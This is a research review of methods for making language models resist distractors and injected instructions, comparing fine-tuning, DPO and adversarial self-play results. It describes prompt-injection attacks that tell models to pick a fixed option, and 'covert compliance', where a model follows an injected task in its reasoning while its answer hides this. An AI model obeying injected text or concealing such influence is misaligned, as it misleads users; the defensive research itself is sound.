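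If models are distracted because they trained on problems in which every fact matters, training on problems with useless facts addresses the cause directly. If they tend to follow hints or stray advice, they would need training on problems that contain hints and advice. A general sensitivity to extra text might not improve with either kind of training, and ordinary training can make it worse. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through its development and found that instability rose substantially during supervised fine-tuning and again during DPO, although clean accuracy improved. Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B were also less stable after such training than before it. A fair test of distractor training therefore needs a second model trained on the same problems without the distractors.

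## Does fine-tuning on a fixed set of distractors protect against distractors of the same kind?

Fine-tuning usually helps, but the benefit ranges from a couple of percentage points to more than fifty, and in one experiment it made a model worse. The gains are largest in tests where the added text included an instruction that the model obeyed before fine-tuning. They are much smaller for irrelevant numbers in school maths problems.

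### How fixed-distractor training works

The trainer starts with ordinary problems that have known answers. Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, use the example of someone who has 2 pencils and buys 3 more. A language model invents an irrelevant quantity, here weight, with a starting value of 220 grams and a final value of 300 grams. A second prompt has the model work this into the text, so that the pencils weigh 220 grams before the purchase and 300 grams after it. There are still 5 pencils. The rules ban any quantity that follows from those already in the problem or shares a unit with them. (The prompt promises the model $200 for obeying every rule and warns that the world will end if it breaks one.)

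A model learns little from a distractor that never causes an error, so some trainers search for harmful ones. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. Distractors that a model wrote from a single prompt lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 77.4%, while distractors found by search lowered it to 32.3%. Part of that difference comes from selection, because the search keeps only the altered questions that the attacked model gets wrong five times out of five. Yang and colleagues report that training on strong distractors helps, both on problems like those in training and on others.

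The trainer then needs target responses for the model to imitate. Anantheswaran and colleagues had GPT-4 write a solution to every training problem. If the problem contained a distractor, the solution also pointed out which quantity was irrelevant. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a stricter method for distractors that are instructions. Each original example appears in several versions, with one to three decoy instructions and up to three passages of irrelevant data. The target response is the same in every version, so the model can do well on all of them only by ignoring the decoys.

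The next step is to filter the distractors, because an automatically written one may change the answer. Two graders checked 310 of the problems that Anantheswaran and colleagues generated and found that 6% had a new answer. In another 18%, the added number gave away a step of the solution, which made the problem easier. The team removed the worst examples the graders found, but the graders saw only a tenth of the problems, so most of the faulty ones probably stayed in.

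The last step is training, which uses the same set of distractors throughout, whereas *Seirênes* renews them as the model learns.

### Irrelevant numbers in school maths

PROBLEMATHIC, the dataset from Anantheswaran and colleagues, has 1,313 simple training problems, which need at most three additions or subtractions, and 613 complex ones, which also involve multiplication or division. People wrote the distractors in the test problems.

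Before any fine-tuning, the distractors lowered the accuracy of twelve large models by an average of 28% in relative terms (the abstract gives 26%). Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, fell from 93.7% to 78.6%, a drop of 15 points, or 16% of its original score. The test sets with and without distractors don't seem to contain the same problems, since many of the scores on simple problems are exact multiples of 1/80 without distractors and of 1/61 with them. Part of the drop may therefore come from a difference in difficulty.

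The fine-tuning experiment avoids this weakness. It compares two copies of each model on the same test problems, one trained on clean problems and the other on problems with distractors. Extra practice at maths therefore can't explain the difference. These are the percentages of test problems with distractors that each copy solved:

| Model | Simple, clean training | Simple, distractor training | Complex, clean training | Complex, distractor training |
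|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.6 | 50.8 | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 50.8 | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.3 | 60.7 | 19.3 | 29.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.4 | 83.9 | 70.2 | 74.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.3 | 88.9 | 84.5 | 86.8 |

The abstract reports a gain of about 8% (percentage points). This roughly matches the first three models, which gained an average of 7.1 points on both simple and complex problems. Across all five models, the average gain was 5.9 points on simple problems and 5.5 on complex ones. The two newer models had less room to improve and gained 2 to 5 points.

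There were only 61 simple test problems, so Llama 2 7B's gain of 8.2 points amounts to five problems, which could easily be chance. But nine of the ten comparisons favour distractor training, which is harder to attribute to chance, even given that all the models took the same tests. A second experiment, on an older dataset called MultiArith, gave similar results. The three older models scored 6.5 to 13.6 points higher under distractors after distractor training than after clean training.

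MultiArith is also the purer test of protection against seen distractors, because the same program generated the distractors for both training and testing. Some of the hand-written distractors in PROBLEMATHIC break the rules that applied in training. For example, a problem about the brown sugar in brownies also mentions the brown sugar used in some cookies, so the irrelevant amount has the same unit as the relevant one.

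A third copy of each model received mixed training, on the clean and distractor problems together. Its average advantage over clean training was only 2.1 points on simple problems and 0.4 on complex ones, which is puzzling because it saw every distractor that the second copy saw. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on solutions that dismiss some quantity as irrelevant learns to look for such a quantity every time, and every problem on this test has one. After mixed training, the model has to judge whether a problem contains anything irrelevant, which is harder and is the skill that matters in practice.

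Anantheswaran and colleagues applied their method to GSM8K to make a second test, GSM-8K-Adv, but they tested only models without this training on it. The drop of up to 24% reported in the abstract seems to come from Qwen2-Math 72B, and it compares a clean score of 96.7% from a public leaderboard with the 73.4% the team measured under distractors. When the team measured both scores, with one worked example in the prompt, the model fell from 96.9% to 83.4%, a drop of 14%.

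### Distractors that come with an instruction

The largest gains come from *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Amazon (2025). They inserted a whole unrelated task into the prompt: a competition maths problem, a programming problem, a logic puzzle, a sequence of brackets to complete, or simple arithmetic. Each task came with an instruction that conflicted with the user's request. On multiple-choice questions, for example, the instruction was to choose option E whatever the question.

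The added task is a distractor, but the instruction makes the whole insertion a prompt injection as well. The instruction seems to cause most of the drop in accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a set of four-option exam questions, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B scored 84.0% without distractors and between 0% and 13% with them. Guessing would give 25%, so only a model that obeys the instruction could do so badly. Conventional injections, which contained the instruction but no puzzle, lowered its score to 1.6%.

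Tool use is an exception. On BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, the conventional injections barely changed Qwen-3-8B's score, which was 55.4% with them and 55.6% without. Adding a programming problem lowered the score to 36.3%, so on this test the distracting task itself caused the drop.

Before training, models differed greatly in how much distractors lowered their accuracy. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 89.2% to less than 1% on MMLU-Redux with every kind of distractor task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never fell below 84.9%. Distractors lowered accuracy most at the end of the prompt, by 60.4% of its original value averaged across models and tests, compared with 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start.

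To build the training data, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of training examples, and inserted a randomly chosen type of task at a random position in each. Three reasoning models answered each prompt three times. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers from 0 to 4 and marked those in which the inserted task had distracted the model. The team discarded prompts that every model handled correctly, then chose about 5,100 of the top-graded responses without distraction for supervised fine-tuning.

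It also made 1,500 preference pairs for DPO, each with a good and a bad response to the same kind of prompt. It kept a pair only if the good response was better in faithfulness, correctness of the steps, completeness and conciseness. Both the judge model and nine paid annotators per pair checked this.

### What the two losses reward

Let $x$ be the full prompt with the distractor inserted, $y_c$ a correct response and $y_d$ a distracted one. The SFT loss is

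$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c)}\left[\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_{c,t} \mid x,\, y_{c,<t}\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{c,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the correct response, $y_{c,<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that token after reading the prompt and the response so far. The sum runs over the whole response, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training set, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as the probabilities rise. The distracted response doesn't appear in the loss. The first words of $y_c$ begin an answer to the user, so the loss directly trains the model to start on the user's question rather than the inserted puzzle.

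The DPO loss takes $y_c$ as the preferred response and $y_d$ as the rejected one. Write $\Delta_c = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$ for the change in the log-probability of the correct response since training began, and $\Delta_d$ for the same change in the distracted one. The loss then shortens to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_d)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_d)\big)\big]$$

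At the start both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the correct response gains 5 and the distracted one loses 15. The difference is 20, so the input to $\sigma$ is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. But the loss is also 0.13 if the correct response *loses* 10 and the distracted one loses 30. DPO rewards the gap between the two, so a model can reduce the loss without becoming more likely to write the correct response.

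Zhang and colleagues tried SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. In the combined version, the frozen copy used in DPO is the model after SFT.

### From 4.5% to 57.8%

SFT followed by DPO raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy under distractors on all five tests. The appendix also gives clean accuracy after training, which makes it possible to work out the remaining degradation:

| Test | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under distractors (%) | Degradation (points) |
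|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 84.0 → 82.1 | 4.5 → 57.8 | 79.5 → 24.3 |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 94.4 → 93.2 | 28.3 → 76.0 | 66.1 → 17.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.0 → 85.6 | 37.1 → 46.8 | 47.9 → 38.8 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 55.6 → 53.4 | 31.5 → 51.1 | 24.1 → 2.3 |
| JudgeLM (grading answers) | 71.2 → 69.2 | 5.8 → 57.3 | 65.4 → 11.9 |

The training removed about two-thirds of the degradation on exam questions and nearly all of it in tool use. Accuracy without distractors didn't rise on four of the five tests, so the model didn't just get better at the tasks. The model improved least on IFEval, perhaps because its prompts are mostly instructions about format and wording, which makes an extra instruction harder to recognise as a distractor.

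The other three models show how much the result depends on the starting point. These are their accuracies under distractors, in per cent, before and after SFT and DPO:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | IFEval | BFCL | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 13.7 → 60.6 | 42.8 → 89.1 | 28.3 → 33.3 | 31.1 → 46.4 | 3.1 → 32.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 7.2 → 55.1 | 37.5 → 79.3 | 14.4 → 18.7 | 20.4 → 23.8 | 2.4 → 15.2 |
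| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30.2 → 39.0 | 77.9 → 81.7 | 16.7 → 18.9 | 19.9 → 22.6 | 5.2 → 3.2 |

DeepSeek-Llama-8B averages 18.9% on IFEval across three kinds of distractor (16.5, 18.1 and 22.0). The paper's main results list 56.6%, an apparent gain of 40 points, but that number is the sum of the three scores.

DeepSeek-Llama-8B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, gained little elsewhere too. On maths it had little to gain, since distractors only lowered its accuracy from 87.2% to 77.9%. On exam questions, almost all of its improvement came from prompts with a programming problem as the distractor. After DPO alone, which hardly changed the model, it wrote an average of 8,780 tokens per prompt and got 18.1% of these questions right. After SFT and DPO it wrote 2,844 tokens and got 41.0% right, presumably because it no longer worked mainly on the programming problem. With logic puzzles as the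 distractor, its accuracy rose only from 26.6% to 28.8%. As a grader it got slightly worse, and the judge model still classed 94% of its answers as distracted when the prompt contained a logic puzzle.

Nearly all the improvement in the four models came from SFT. DPO alone produced no overall gain, although the paper describes its results as the most modest gains. With DPO alone, accuracy under distractors changed by between −4.1 and +1.3 points, and it fell in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and test.

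### How similar were the training and test distractors?

The training and test distractors were very similar. Zhang and colleagues drew the training distractors from the same five categories, with the same set-up, that they used for the attacks. They then tested the trained models on three of those categories, always inserting the distractor in the middle of the prompt. The competition maths problems came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Unless the team held some back, the test used the same problems as the training.

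The wording around the tasks was also standard. The published templates all begin by telling the model to do something "before evaluating the answers". The conventional injections were in brackets labelled as a hidden instruction, and the paper describes the other insertions as hidden instruction blocks too. If the same label appeared in training and testing, a model could do well by ignoring any text that followed it. A test with the label removed and the templates reworded would show how much of the gain depends on this wording.

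The users' tasks differed more than the distractors did. The training prompts covered maths, programming and following instructions, but Qwen-3-8B also improved greatly at grading answers, which they did not cover. What it learned about these insertions evidently wasn't tied to one type of question.

### Why did DPO work in another experiment?

Huang and colleagues used DPO without SFT and got large gains. Their distractors, which they call "contextual distraction", are plausible sentences that contain no instructions but make a multiple-choice question harder to answer. For example, one question asks where it never stops raining. The correct option is that no such place exists, but the added text mentions frequent rain in tropical regions and a city known for overcast skies.

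A tree search found these sentences. At each step, a model writes one new version of the question for every wrong option, with text meant to draw the reader towards that option. The attacked model answers each version five times, and the search continues from the versions it got wrong most often. The search discards any version whose meaning has changed and limits the text to ten times its original length. Five students reviewed 800 of the results and found that the correct answer was unchanged in 91% to 99% of them, depending on the dataset.

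The team first tried a prompt that told models to concentrate on the key parts of the question. Across seven models, this changed accuracy under distractors by between −1.3 and +2.6 points. It then trained three small models on preference pairs, using about 1,200 pairs for training and testing combined and keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split:

| Model | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
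|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25.7 | 43.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.2 | 44.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5 | 68.0 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 56.8% on the same test without the fine-tuning. The test set is a fifth of the 1,200 pairs, or about 240, so even Gemma's gain of 17.5 points is about four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less certain that the models learned to ignore distractors, because the experiment has no copy trained on the same questions without them. The two published examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, both have a sceptical correct answer (it doesn't rain all the time anywhere, and coffee doesn't affect growth). A model could learn from the training pairs to prefer sceptical options and improve on such questions without getting better at ignoring distractors. The text added to the coffee question is also a doubtful distractor,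 because the claim that caffeine in adolescence may affect bone density and growth is evidence for the wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues argue that the models gained focus rather than knowledge, because most of the answers that were originally wrong stayed wrong (82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini). This figure makes sense if it refers to questions the model got wrong without a distractor. It can't refer to the questions with distractors, because the model got 80.5% of those wrong before training, and if 82.1% of these had stayed wrong, its accuracy afterwards could not have exceeded 34%. On the first reading, the figure supports the argument, but about 18% of the questions became correct, so the training also did something other than restore focus.

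Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, published the study at the NeurIPS conference under this new title.

Several differences could explain why DPO worked here and failed for Zhang and colleagues, who used a similar number of pairs. Huang and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same four datasets, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested on exam questions, tool-use tasks and grading tasks that looked unlike their training prompts. Response length may also matter. A reasoning model's response can run to thousands of tokens, and DPO compares whole responses, so the few words in which the model turns to the puzzle are a small part of what DPO adjusts.

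Models may already be able to rank good responses above distracted ones. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), which also deals with distractor instructions, every model tested assigned a higher per-token probability to the good responses before any remedy was applied. To reduce distraction, the paper uses reinforcement learning on 2,000 generated examples, which trains the model on responses it produces itself.

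### When SFT makes things worse

Lee and colleagues got the opposite result with SFT. They built a training set, NoisyInstruct, with the same three kinds of distractor as their benchmark: random documents, random chat histories and look-alike passages. They took the underlying texts from different sources than the benchmark's and removed overlaps with a similarity check. Some training examples also contained a helpful hint, alone or next to a distractor. After SFT on this set, Qwen3-4B's overall score under distractors fell by 32% to 41%, depending on the kind of distractor. Its score on AIME 2025 with random documents fell from 18.7% to 11.3%.

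The overall score is again a harmonic mean, but this model's ordinary average across the eleven scores also falls with random documents, from 46.6% to 31.9%. For the second model, DeepSeek-Llama-8B, the choice of average changes the conclusion. Lee and colleagues report that SFT lowered its overall score with random documents by 23%, but the ordinary average rose from 36.2% to 41.3%. The harmonic mean fell mostly because one tool-use score dropped from 1.7% to 1.1%. With look-alike passages, both averages rose. SFT therefore clearly harmed one of the two models and had mixed effects on the other.

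Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. That fits the breadth of Qwen3-4B's losses, which affected all eleven datasets with random documents. But the Amazon experiment greatly improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and the responses used for training may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained their models only on correct responses from strong reasoning models, chosen over several rounds. Training on responses that are worse than the model's own, or in an unfamiliar style, can lower its accuracy whether or not the prompts contain distractors. Neither group tested this by training a copy of the model on the same responses with the distractors removed from the prompts.

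Reinforcement learning on the same NoisyInstruct data, with a reward for correct final answers, did better. Qwen3-4B's overall score rose by 7% with random documents, 13% with chat histories and 28% with look-alike passages. Its AIME score rose by 9 to 13 points in all three conditions. Such an even rise could mean the model became better at competition maths in general, and only its scores without distractors after training could rule that out.

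### Does ordinary RLVR make models more distractible?

Zhang and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, from just before and just after the RLVR stage of its training, which used no distractors. They write that RLVR improved clean accuracy and made the model more vulnerable to distractors, but their table of results shows the reverse. The column labelled as the RLVR model has slightly lower clean accuracy (30.3% against 32.5% on maths, 49.3% against 49.6% on exam questions) and higher accuracy in all ten comparisons with distractors. For example, it scores 9.7% against 0.7% when arithmetic tasks are added to exam questions.

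A labelling mistake is the most likely explanation, because swapping the two column labels would make the table agree with both the text and its own caption. But the numbers can't settle which version is right, and even with the labels swapped, they would describe only one pair of models. They provide no evidence about RLVR on problems that contain distractors.

### Hidden compliance

Accuracy shows whether a distractor changed the answer, but a user may also want to know whether the response discloses the distractor's influence. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to sort the distracted responses of six untrained models into three groups. In *overt* compliance, the response openly acknowledges the inserted instruction. In *implicit* compliance, the model follows the instruction without mentioning it. In *covert* compliance, the reasoning shows the model carrying out the inserted task,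 but the final answer looks as if it came from the user's question alone.

Covert compliance made up 75% of R1's distracted responses, 54% of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's, 42% of Qwen-3-8B's and 30% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude had far fewer distracted responses than R1, so these percentages don't show how often each model complied covertly overall. The word "covert" may suggest more intent than the evidence supports, because at least one of the inserted instructions told the model not to mention it, and a model that kept quiet may simply have been following that instruction.

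The final answer can be the same whether or not the model's reasoning worked through the inserted puzzle. This matters when choosing responses for SFT, because a filter that checks only final answers could accept a response that worked through the puzzle and still reached the right answer. The model would then learn to work through such puzzles too.

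## Does it help to generate new distractors as the model learns?

Generating new distractors as the model learns probably helps, but most of the evidence concerns accuracy on ordinary problems rather than resistance to distractors. In the main experiment, evolving-distractor training raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems without distractors by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the best ordinary reinforcement learning on the same budget. Degradation also fell on two of three distractor tests, but the experiment can't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved that too. Attackers who search again after adversarial training usually still find inputs that work, although they must search harder.

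### Why fixed distractors lose their force

A model in RLVR learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

Suppose a distractor initially makes the model fail half the time. In groups of eight attempts, 99% of the groups are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. Once the model succeeds 90% of the time, 57% of the groups are mixed, and at 98% only 15% are. Training still uses computation on the other 85%, but the model learns nothing from them.

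Even a mixed group teaches less as it becomes one-sided. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, showed that when $k$ of $G$ attempts are correct, the update to the model is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{S}_1 - \bar{S}_0\big)$$

Here $\bar{S}_1$ is the average change to the weights that would make the correct attempts more probable, and $\bar{S}_0$ is the same average for the wrong attempts. With eight attempts, the factor in front is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when seven are correct and zero when all eight are.

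The formula is symmetrical, so a distractor that nearly always makes the model fail is as useless as one that never does. A useful distractor moderately harms the current model's performance, and a list written before training can't keep doing that as the model learns. With a fixed list, the model can also learn to recognise the phrases or their standard wording (a possible weakness of the Amazon experiment) without learning to judge what is relevant.

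Zhang and colleagues measured this loss of force in their work on Seirênes. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with distractors from three sources. The untrained model wrote one set in advance, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote another in advance, and the third came from an adversary that kept learning during training. At each training step, they compared the model's success rate with and without the distractors. These are the numbers of steps at which the distractors cost more than 5 percentage points:

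| Source of the distractors | Steps 1–103 | Steps 104–206 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the untrained model | 9 | 4 |
| Fixed, from Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 1 |
| Evolving | 19 | 21 |

The decline in the two fixed sets fits the theory, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain it. The difference in total strong steps (13 and 5 for the fixed sets, 40 for the evolving distractors) is more convincing, even though the 40 came in runs of up to 11 and so are not independent. The evolving distractors were also stronger in the first half of training, before a fixed list would have had much time to lose its effect. Their effect was modest at every stage, with a median drop of between 3 and 4 points.

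### One model in two roles

Seirênes takes its name from the Sirens of Greek myth. A single model acts as both solver and adversary, and only the prompt determines which. Each training problem goes through three stages:

1. As the solver, the model attempts the problem eight times with nothing added. The share of correct answers is the clean success rate.
2. As the adversary, the model writes two misleading "hints" for the same problem.
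3. As the solver again, the model attempts the problem eight times with each hint. This gives a hinted success rate for each of them.

A program checks all 24 answers against the same key. The adversary's reward for a hint is the clean success rate minus the hinted success rate:

| Correct without the hint | Correct with the hint | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 |
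| 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | −0.375 |

The reward cannot exceed the clean success rate. If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, even a hint that makes every attempt fail gets a reward of only 0.25. This limit is sensible because a failure on a problem the model rarely solves is weak evidence that the hint caused it. The adversary therefore gets the highest rewards on problems that the model normally solves but fails with the hint. A hint that helps the model gets a negative reward.

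Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so each reward is noisy. On a problem that the model solves half the time, a hint that has no effect still has a 23% chance of getting a reward of 0.25 or more by luck, and the same chance of getting −0.25 or less. These errors cancel over many hints, but they slow the adversary's learning.

After the three stages, training raises the probability of each hint's words in proportion to the hint's reward, or lowers it if the reward is negative. The solver learns from the usual group scores on its hinted attempts, and also trains on its clean attempts, which should preserve its skill on ordinary problems. These updates all change the same set of weights.

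One weakness is that the adversary's reward doesn't depend on whether the hint leaves the problem unchanged. If a hint added a condition that changed the correct answer, a solver that answered the new problem correctly would be marked wrong against the old answer key, and the adversary would earn a high reward. The hints that Zhang and colleagues published are mostly arguments that start with a valid step and then make an unjustified one, and they don't change the problem.

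In one example, the solver has to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that keep their value when read in the base one higher than their largest digit. The number 72, for instance, is read in base 8 and becomes 7 × 8 + 2 = 58, so it doesn't count. The answer is 279, made up of the 271 numbers that contain a 9 (their base is 10) and the single digits from 1 to 8. The adversary's hint was an argument that only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2 were likely to keep their value.

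In one attempt, the model rejected the hint and answered 279. In another, it answered 271, which the paper presents as a failure to resist the hint. But the model called the hint incorrect in that attempt too. Its actual mistake was leaving out the numbers from 1 to 8, which it might have done without any hint.

These hints are distractors because they don't change the correct answer, but they are also false claims about the problem. They are more like the question about whether the answer might be around 175 than the remark about cats. A model could learn to distrust bad arguments and still include an irrelevant number of peaches in its calculation.

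### Gains on ordinary problems

Zhang and colleagues tested clean accuracy on seven sets of maths problems, mostly from competitions. They compared Seirênes with DAPO and Dr.GRPO, two widely used versions of ordinary RLVR, and gave each method the same training budget. These are the averages over the seven sets:

| Model | Before training (%) | DAPO (%) | Dr.GRPO (%) | Seirênes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
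| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | – | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.7 | 60.1 | – | 63.9 |

Seirênes scored higher than ordinary RLVR on all seven sets with each of the three models. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of a 4-point lead could be luck, but luck is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Memorised solutions are also an unlikely explanation, because two of the competitions took place in February 2026, after Alibaba had released all three models, and Qwen3-4B's score on one of them rose from 31.9% to 39.4%.

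Seirênes makes three times as many attempts per problem as ordinary RLVR with groups of eight, so the extra practice might explain its lead. To check this, the team trained three versions for 40 hours on identical hardware: DAPO with 8 clean attempts per problem, DAPO with 24 clean attempts, and Seirênes with 8 clean and 16 hinted attempts. Seirênes had the highest score on AIME 2025 at the end and was still improving, so more attempts at clean problems were evidently not a substitute for the hints.

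Training with misleading hints makes a model better at problems without hints. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the hints expose shortcuts in the model's reasoning that ordinary problems leave hidden. A simpler explanation may be that the hints make easy problems harder. A problem that the model solves 98% of the time rarely gives a mixed group, so the model learns almost nothing from it. If a hint lowers the success rate to 90%, the share of mixed groups rises from 15% to 57%, and the model can learn from the problem again. If this explanation is right, other ways of making easy problems harder might work as well.

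The method also drops problems that have become too easy. By step 206, it had dropped 52% of the 6,853 training problems for Qwen3-4B because the model solved them with and without hints. The team estimates that this saved about a third of the computation, but Seirênes still uses more computation per training step than ordinary RLVR.

### Does the adversary have to keep learning?

Evolving hints also gave higher clean accuracy than both fixed sets, including Gemini's, when Zhang and colleagues compared them on Qwen3-4B. Fixed hints improved on ordinary reinforcement learning but levelled off earlier than evolving ones.

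This comparison changes several things at once. The evolving hints are new at each step, and they come from an adversary that has learned to cause errors. The model also practises writing wrong arguments, which may teach it some maths. To separate these effects, one could save the hints from a finished Seirênes run and train a fresh copy of the model on that fixed list. If the fresh copy did equally well, strong hints would be enough without renewing them.

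Li and colleagues came closer to separating the effects, though with a different kind of misleading text. They cut off a correct solution written by the model and have an editor alter roughly the next tenth of the text to include a false statement, such as changing "10 − 1 = 9" to "10 − 1 = 8". The model must then continue and still reach the right answer. As in Seirênes, the same model acts as both editor and solver, and the editor earns a reward when the solver fails.

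They trained each of four models with three different editors. One editor received no training in causing errors, one was OpenAI's GPT-5, and one learned alongside the solver. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that the models solved after a false edit, which always came from GPT-5 in the test:

| Model | Before training | Untrained editor | GPT-5 as editor | Learning editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
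| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.8 | 30.8 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 10.2 | 23.1 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9 | 33.2 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 40.2 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

The learning editor produced the best results with every model, even though the test favoured the models that had trained on GPT-5's edits. But its lead over GPT-5, which did not adapt to the solver, was only 2.7 to 4.7 points. A capable editor seems to provide most of the benefit even if it learns nothing during training. On this evidence, the main advantage of a learning editor is that a small model can train itself without help from a much larger one.

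A learning adversary can also be too strong for the solver. If the solver recovers from only 1% of the false edits, a group of eight attempts contains a success 8% of the time. With the 64 attempts that Li and colleagues used, this rises only to 47%, so they added a form of imitation. The model receives the true and false versions of a step side by side and writes a short correction. Training then makes that correction more probable when the model receives only the false version. Without imitation, Qwen3-4B reached only 28.5% with the learning editor, which is lower than its score with imitation and the untrained editor. Seirênes didn't need anything similar, probably because its hints lowered the solver's score by only a few points.

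An older experiment with human adversaries suggests that generating new adversarial examples as the model learns takes time to help. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, paid people to write sentences that did or did not follow from a given paragraph. Over 20 rounds, one group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and one tried to fool a model retrained after every round. The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's sentences and tested each model on about 1,000 sentences written by experts.

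After 20 rounds, training on sentences written against the retrained model gave the best results. It led to 26% fewer errors than training on sentences written without a model, and also did significantly better than training on sentences written against the unchanging model. For the first four rounds, however, the sentences written without a model were the most useful, so a short trial could underestimate the benefit of evolving distractors.

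*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison in safety training. A model learns to refuse harmful requests while an attacker learns to get around the refusals. The model's safety improved by 17.33% more than when the attacker stayed the same.

### Did the training improve resistance to distractors?

Higher clean accuracy is welcome, but a defence against distractors should reduce the harm they do. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions to which Gemini 3 Flash had added distractors, using different prompts from those in training. GSMIR adds related but irrelevant sentences to school maths problems. The other two sets add distracting text to multiple-choice questions, using the method of *Adaptive Distraction*. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

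| Test | Degradation before (points) | Degradation after Seirênes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSMIR (school maths) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU-Perturb (exam questions) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA-Perturb (elementary science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |
| Average | 10.46 | 8.06 |

Average degradation fell by 2.4 points, or 23%, and well over half of that drop came from the exam questions. Degradation didn't fall on GSMIR, the test most like the example of Liz's peaches. It had little room to fall, since the distractors lowered the untrained model's score by only 3 points. Still, it is surprising that training on maths problems helped with exam and science questions but not with maths.

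The larger problem is that the distractor tests include no model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. DAPO and Dr.GRPO appear in the clean tests but not in these. Training on maths might by itself make a model more resistant to distractors, so none of the 2.4 points can be confidently credited to the adversary.

Three methods in the results train a model with *helpful* hints, and none of them reduced average degradation. One of them, InT, raised Qwen3-4B's clean accuracy by 5.5 points, about as much as Dr.GRPO did, but average degradation rose to 11.19 points. This is some evidence that getting better at maths doesn't automatically make a model more resistant to distractors. It doesn't replace the missing comparison, because helpful hints may teach a model to trust added text, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

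The models trained on fixed hints are missing from the distractor tests as well. The experiment therefore shows that evolving hints give higher clean accuracy than fixed ones, but not that they protect better against distractors. The team could make that comparison with the models it had already trained.

The team also reports a rise from 83.9% to 88.2% on MATH-Perturb, a set of competition problems with altered numbers or structure. The alterations change the problem itself, so this result shows that the model got better at unfamiliar maths problems but provides little evidence about how it handles distractors.

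### What happens when the attacker searches again?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with success rates above 90% for most of the defences.

Seirênes includes a kind of adaptive attack, because its adversary keeps searching for hints that harm the current model's performance. The adversary kept finding them throughout training. In the second half of training, hints still lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate by more than 5 points at 21 of 103 steps. In a run about three times as long with Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate with hints also stayed below the clean rate. This gives training the supply of useful distractors it needs, but it also means that the finished model remains vulnerable to new hints. An outside attacker with more computation or a stronger model might do more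 damage than the built-in adversary, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

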